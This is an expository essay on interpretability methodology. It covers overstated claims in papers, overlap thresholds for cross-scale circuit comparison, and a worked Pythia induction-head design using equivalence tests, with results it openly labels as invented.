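The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that interpretability papers often use stronger wording than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read 50 papers and rated each claim twice on the causal ladder, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording implied. The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of 185 claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In 12.4% of all claims it was two rungs too high, typically because a paper described a probing result with a word like "encodes". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstated claims, at 64%. Overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the text.

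These figures depend heavily on the rater. When seven language models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus's rate fell to 42%. Agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, below the researchers' target of 0.6. The study also counted hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

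Under their checklist, authors state what they measured, which rung their evidence reaches, which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and which models and tasks the claim covers. Verbs are a poor guide to the strength of a claim, even in this paper. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, but the raters' guide puts "encodes" on the top rung. It is safer to name the intervention and its result, as the table does.

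### Overlap thresholds in Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity, a website that organises existing tests into a framework for auditing circuit claims, offers a single score for comparing circuits across model sizes. Its main pages name no author, institution or accompanying paper, and its taxonomy is dated 16 May 2026. Its method for cross-scale transfer pairs components of the smaller and larger models' circuits by role and relative depth. The score is the overlap, meaning the share of the larger model's circuit that has a counterpart in the smaller one's. A circuit is classed as "scale-invariant" if the overlap is above 70% and "scale-specific" if it is below 30%. An overlap of 40% to 70% means that the core transfers and the periphery varies. The website's page on cross-scale transfer gives no reason for these cutoffs and doesn't classify overlaps from 30% to 40%. Barez and colleagues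 acknowledge that the thresholds in their own evaluation framework may similarly lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating on data.

The score also penalises larger circuits. Suppose the small model's circuit has 26 heads, the large model's has 90, and the researcher pairs each small-model head with one large-model head. The overlap can't exceed 26/90, or 29%, so the scheme would classify the circuit as scale-specific even if every small-model head had a counterpart. If the researcher instead matches a role to every head within a range of depths, a wide enough range could push the score towards 100%. Overlap is also weak evidence about function, as the copying circuits in Pythia showed.

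The page also includes a check that the matched components are similarly faithful. The framework's general principles are better than its cutoffs. Under the framework, no single high score validates a circuit claim, and a claim is only as strong as its least-supported dimension. Under it, a circuit supported only by the data that suggested it also does not yet count as validated, which is a good argument for advance prediction. Its audit of the indirect object circuit lists the circuit's presence at other GPT-2 sizes as untested, although Merullo and colleagues had already found the same types of head in GPT-2 Medium.

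### A worked design for copying in Pythia

The following design tests copying in the Pythia suite. Its results are invented, but the model details are real. In prompts like those Bayat Makou and colleagues used, a short sequence of words reappears after ten distractors, and the model must continue it with the same target word as before. The hypothesis is that models of every size do this with the two-step circuit of previous-token heads and induction heads.

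The researcher develops this account on ten seeds of Pythia-160M, ten seeds of Pythia-410M and the single run of Pythia-1B, and holds back the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Bayat Makou and colleagues stopped at 1.4B on this task, so their results don't cover either held-back model. But Venkatesh has already ablated heads in Pythia-6.9B on another induction task, so the researcher should say whether that result influenced the predictions.

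Every model must first do the task, which here means choosing the target on at least 90% of prompts. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests, the models from 160M to 1.4B all had at least 92.9% accuracy, while Pythia-70M had between 30% and 67%, depending on how common the words were. The design therefore leaves out Pythia-70M, so that a missing ability is not mistaken for a different mechanism.

Accuracy this close to the ceiling is a poor measure of damage. If an ablation lowers one model's logit difference from 8 to 4 and another's from 3 to −1, only the second model starts giving wrong answers, although both lost 4 logits. The design therefore uses the logit difference, defined as the target's logit minus the average logit of the ten distractors. A model with no preference between the target and the distractors scores zero, so $E$, the share of performance lost beyond what random ablations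 remove, needs no correction for chance.

The result can depend on whether the researcher reports the drop in logits or as a percentage of the original value. The drop in logits was the same for the two models above, but it was 50% of the original value in one and 133% in the other. The researcher has to choose the measure before seeing the data.

### Which heads to ablate

The number of heads ablated matters just as much. Ten heads are 7% of the 144 in Pythia-160M but 1% of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B, so ablating ten in each could make the mechanism look weaker in the larger model. Ablating the top 2% would remove three heads from the smaller model and 20 from the larger, and the 20 might include some with other functions. This design ablates every head above a fixed induction score, then repeats the test with a fixed number of heads and with a fixed share. If the result depends on which rule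 is used, any claim of transfer has to include the rule.

Tied scores also make it hard to rank heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared ordinary and sparse versions of a transformer with about 416 million parameters. The two versions' top ten heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. A fixed tie-breaking rule can pick the same head numbers in both models even when the scores don't favor those heads. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes ties in its checklist for circuit claims, along with random seeds, held-out data and null baselines. The paper's own example, a toy explanation of the indirect object circuit, met most of the criteria but failed on seeds and ties.

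The search for heads should cover all layers. Layer 5 of 12 in Pythia-160M is at about the same relative depth as layer 13 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, so a search of layer 5 alone would probably miss the larger model's induction heads. If the researcher predicts a position, they should specify whether they mean absolute or relative depth.

The researcher selects heads using half of the prompts and measures $E$ on the other half. The control is 100 random sets of heads that match the targeted set in number and layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. *MechRL* (2026) similarly checks whole circuits by replacing each with a random subgraph of the same size to test whether the particular edges matter. The researcher should also repeat the ablation with function-vector heads excluded.

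### Testing for equivalence

Suppose $E$ averages 60% in the ten 160M models, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 57% in the ten 410M models, with a standard deviation of 7. A t-test of the 3-point difference gives p = 0.38, which is not significant. This doesn't show that the sizes are equivalent, because a study with too few models can miss even a large difference. Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

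An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would still be unimportant. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is $-\delta$ or lower, and that it is $\delta$ or higher. If $\hat\Delta$ is the observed difference and $s$ and $n$ are the standard deviation and number of models at each size, the statistics are

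$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{SE}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - \delta}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here $SE$ is $\sqrt{6.4 + 4.9}$, or 3.36 points. With a margin of 10 points, $T_-$ is 13/3.36 = 3.87 and $T_+$ is −7/3.36 = −2.08. Both are beyond the critical value of 1.74 in magnitude, and the larger p-value is 0.026, so the 160M and 410M models are equivalent within 10 points. The 90% confidence interval of −2.8 to 8.8 points supports the same conclusion because it lies inside the margin.

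With three models of each size and the same averages and spreads, an ordinary t-test would again find no significant difference. But the 90% interval would run from about −10 to 16 points, and the equivalence test would fail too. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined. A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports a comparison of two learning rates on a language task, where accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points. The 90% interval, from 0.28 to 0.52, excluded zero but was well within the paper's margin of 1 point.

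The verdict depends on the margin, and the invented result would be undetermined with a margin of 8 points instead of 10. The noise floor is a reasonable starting point for choosing the margin. Two randomly chosen 160M models would typically differ by about 9 points, so a 10-point margin treats a change of size as unimportant if its effect is about as large as that of a change of seed. But the margin shouldn't depend on the noise floor alone, because noisier models would then get a wider margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compared two kinds of probe across ten models, set its margin at twice a tolerance it had measured between layers.

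When there is no better basis for choosing an equivalence margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has enough power to detect. This seems too lenient for claiming that models share the same mechanism. With five seeds per size, the margin in this example would be about 15 points, so averages of 60% and 46% could count as equivalent if the researchers measured them precisely enough.

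Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs needed at each size. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs and $\pi$ the desired chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference,

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where the $z$ values are quantiles of the normal distribution. For an 80% chance with a 10-point margin, this gives ten runs, or 11 with their correction for small samples. Pythia's ten seeds are therefore barely enough, and a 5-point margin would require about 39. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer. They found that an earlier comparison with two runs per method had had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

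Using more prompts makes the estimate of each model's $E$ more precise, but estimating how much $E$ varies between training runs requires testing models from more runs. The researcher should also decide in advance whether to include the two 410M runs that had spikes in their training loss.

### Predictions for the two larger models

An equivalence test isn't possible at 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, because Pythia has only one standard run at each size. The researcher can instead predict a range for each model. The 20 seeded models have an average $E$ of 58.5% and a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. A 90% prediction interval for one more model is therefore

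$$58.5 \pm 1.73 \times 7.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{20}}$$

or 45% to 72%. This assumes that the average doesn't change with size and that large models vary between seeds about as much as small ones do. The researcher records this range along with the prompts, the code, the rule for choosing heads and four other predictions, and only then runs the larger models. The results below are invented.

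| Test | Prediction | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | At least 90% of prompts | 99% | 99% |
| Ablate the induction heads and measure $E$ | 45% to 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Give the induction heads their outputs from a prompt with another target | The answer changes to that target in at least 70% of pairs | 86% | 79% |
| Corrupt what the induction heads receive from previous-token heads | Their attention to the target falls by at least half | 74% | 68% |
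| Ablate the induction heads while the model recalls capital cities | $E$ is below 10% | 2% | 4% |

The account passes every test at 2.8B and fails only the ablation test at 6.9B. The failure can't come from a different number of layers or heads, because both models have 32 layers and 1,024 heads. Backup heads are a likely explanation. They could replace the missing output of ablated heads without correcting a wrong output that is swapped in, so the swap would still work. The researcher could check whether other heads contribute more after the ablation, and then ablate those as well.

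But that explanation came from the 6.9B results, so those results can't also be used to test it. Pythia-12B could provide a separate test. The low $E$ could also be an accident of one training run. For now, the researcher could write that the account developed at 160M to 1B predicted four of five results in Pythia-6.9B but overestimated the effect of ablation. The evidence for a shared algorithm is still good, but the claim of an equal causal role fails at this size.

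The strength of the evidence depends partly on how easily a wrong account could have passed. If $E$ were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, one model's $E$ would fall within the predicted range 27% of the time, and two independent models' values would both do so about 7% of the time. Passing the ablation test at both sizes would therefore be fairly good evidence, but much weaker if the range had been 20% to 90%. The researcher should also record what rival accounts predict. For example, a low $E$ would support the view that other heads take over copying in larger models, but only if swapping the induction heads' outputs also failed.

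Two new sizes are too few to establish a trend, and pooling data from several models can create a false one. Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled data from five Pythia models and found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's size and the share of its edges common to all conditions, but the correlation within individual models averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the models, and five models were too few to separate the effects of model size, number of connections and task accuracy.

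### Controls with known answers

A finding that two model sizes share a mechanism means little unless the same tests can detect when two models use different ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues' small transformers, which copied under one cue and answered from a memorised table under another, could serve as a control. The researcher would train narrow and wide versions and pick prompts on which copying and recall give the same answer. The narrow networks would get the copying cue and the wide ones the memory cue. The two sizes would then give the same answers by different mechanisms, so the ablation and the swap should both show a clear mismatch.

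This control is easy to pass because the two rules use almost entirely separate components. Copy suppression on the indirect object task would be a harder control. It has opposite effects in Pythia and GPT-2 small, but much of the rest of the circuit is similar, so a good test should detect the change of sign without classifying the whole circuit as different.

The tests should also give a positive result when two models do share a mechanism. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Tests of transfer across scale could be checked in a similar way, using hand-built networks of two sizes that run the same algorithm.

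A control can also reveal that the margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the loss of models with different ways of routing tokens. Five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03. The study's control was a different kind of router, whose loss was lower by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The study also reports that all ten pairs were equivalent at a "generous" margin of 0.05. But the control's interval lies within that margin, so the control would also have passed the test.

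### When a working tool is enough

Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers argue for a more pragmatic approach, which would make much of this effort unnecessary. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks where success would be progress towards their ultimate goal, and judge their methods by how models behave on those tasks. For example, the direction mapped from Qwen3-1.7B to the 235B model shortened the larger model's answers by 35%, and someone who only wants shorter answers has little reason to care whether both models produce them the same way.

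This seems right when researchers can test the tool on the larger model under the conditions in which they will use it. Evidence that a small model has the same mechanism then adds little, because they used the small model only to find something to try.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a related view from Leo Gao, who expects deeper mechanistic understanding to be what carries over when models change. The argument is strongest for situations that are hard to test directly, such as rare or dangerous ones.

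Evidence about mechanisms is also limited, because researchers gather it on a finite set of prompts. How similar two models' representations must be depends on the tool. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires recovering a model's representation only up to an affine map. Steering may require finding the right group of dimensions, and editing a particular fact requires finding the individual elements. A probe could therefore transfer to a larger model even if the corresponding edit fails there.

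Knowing the mechanism can also help predict which tools will fail. In the invented results, a tool that suppresses copying by ablating induction heads would work much less well in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-2.8B, while one that replaces the heads' outputs would work in both. A researcher who had tested only the first tool, and only at 2.8B, would have no warning of the drop at 6.9B.
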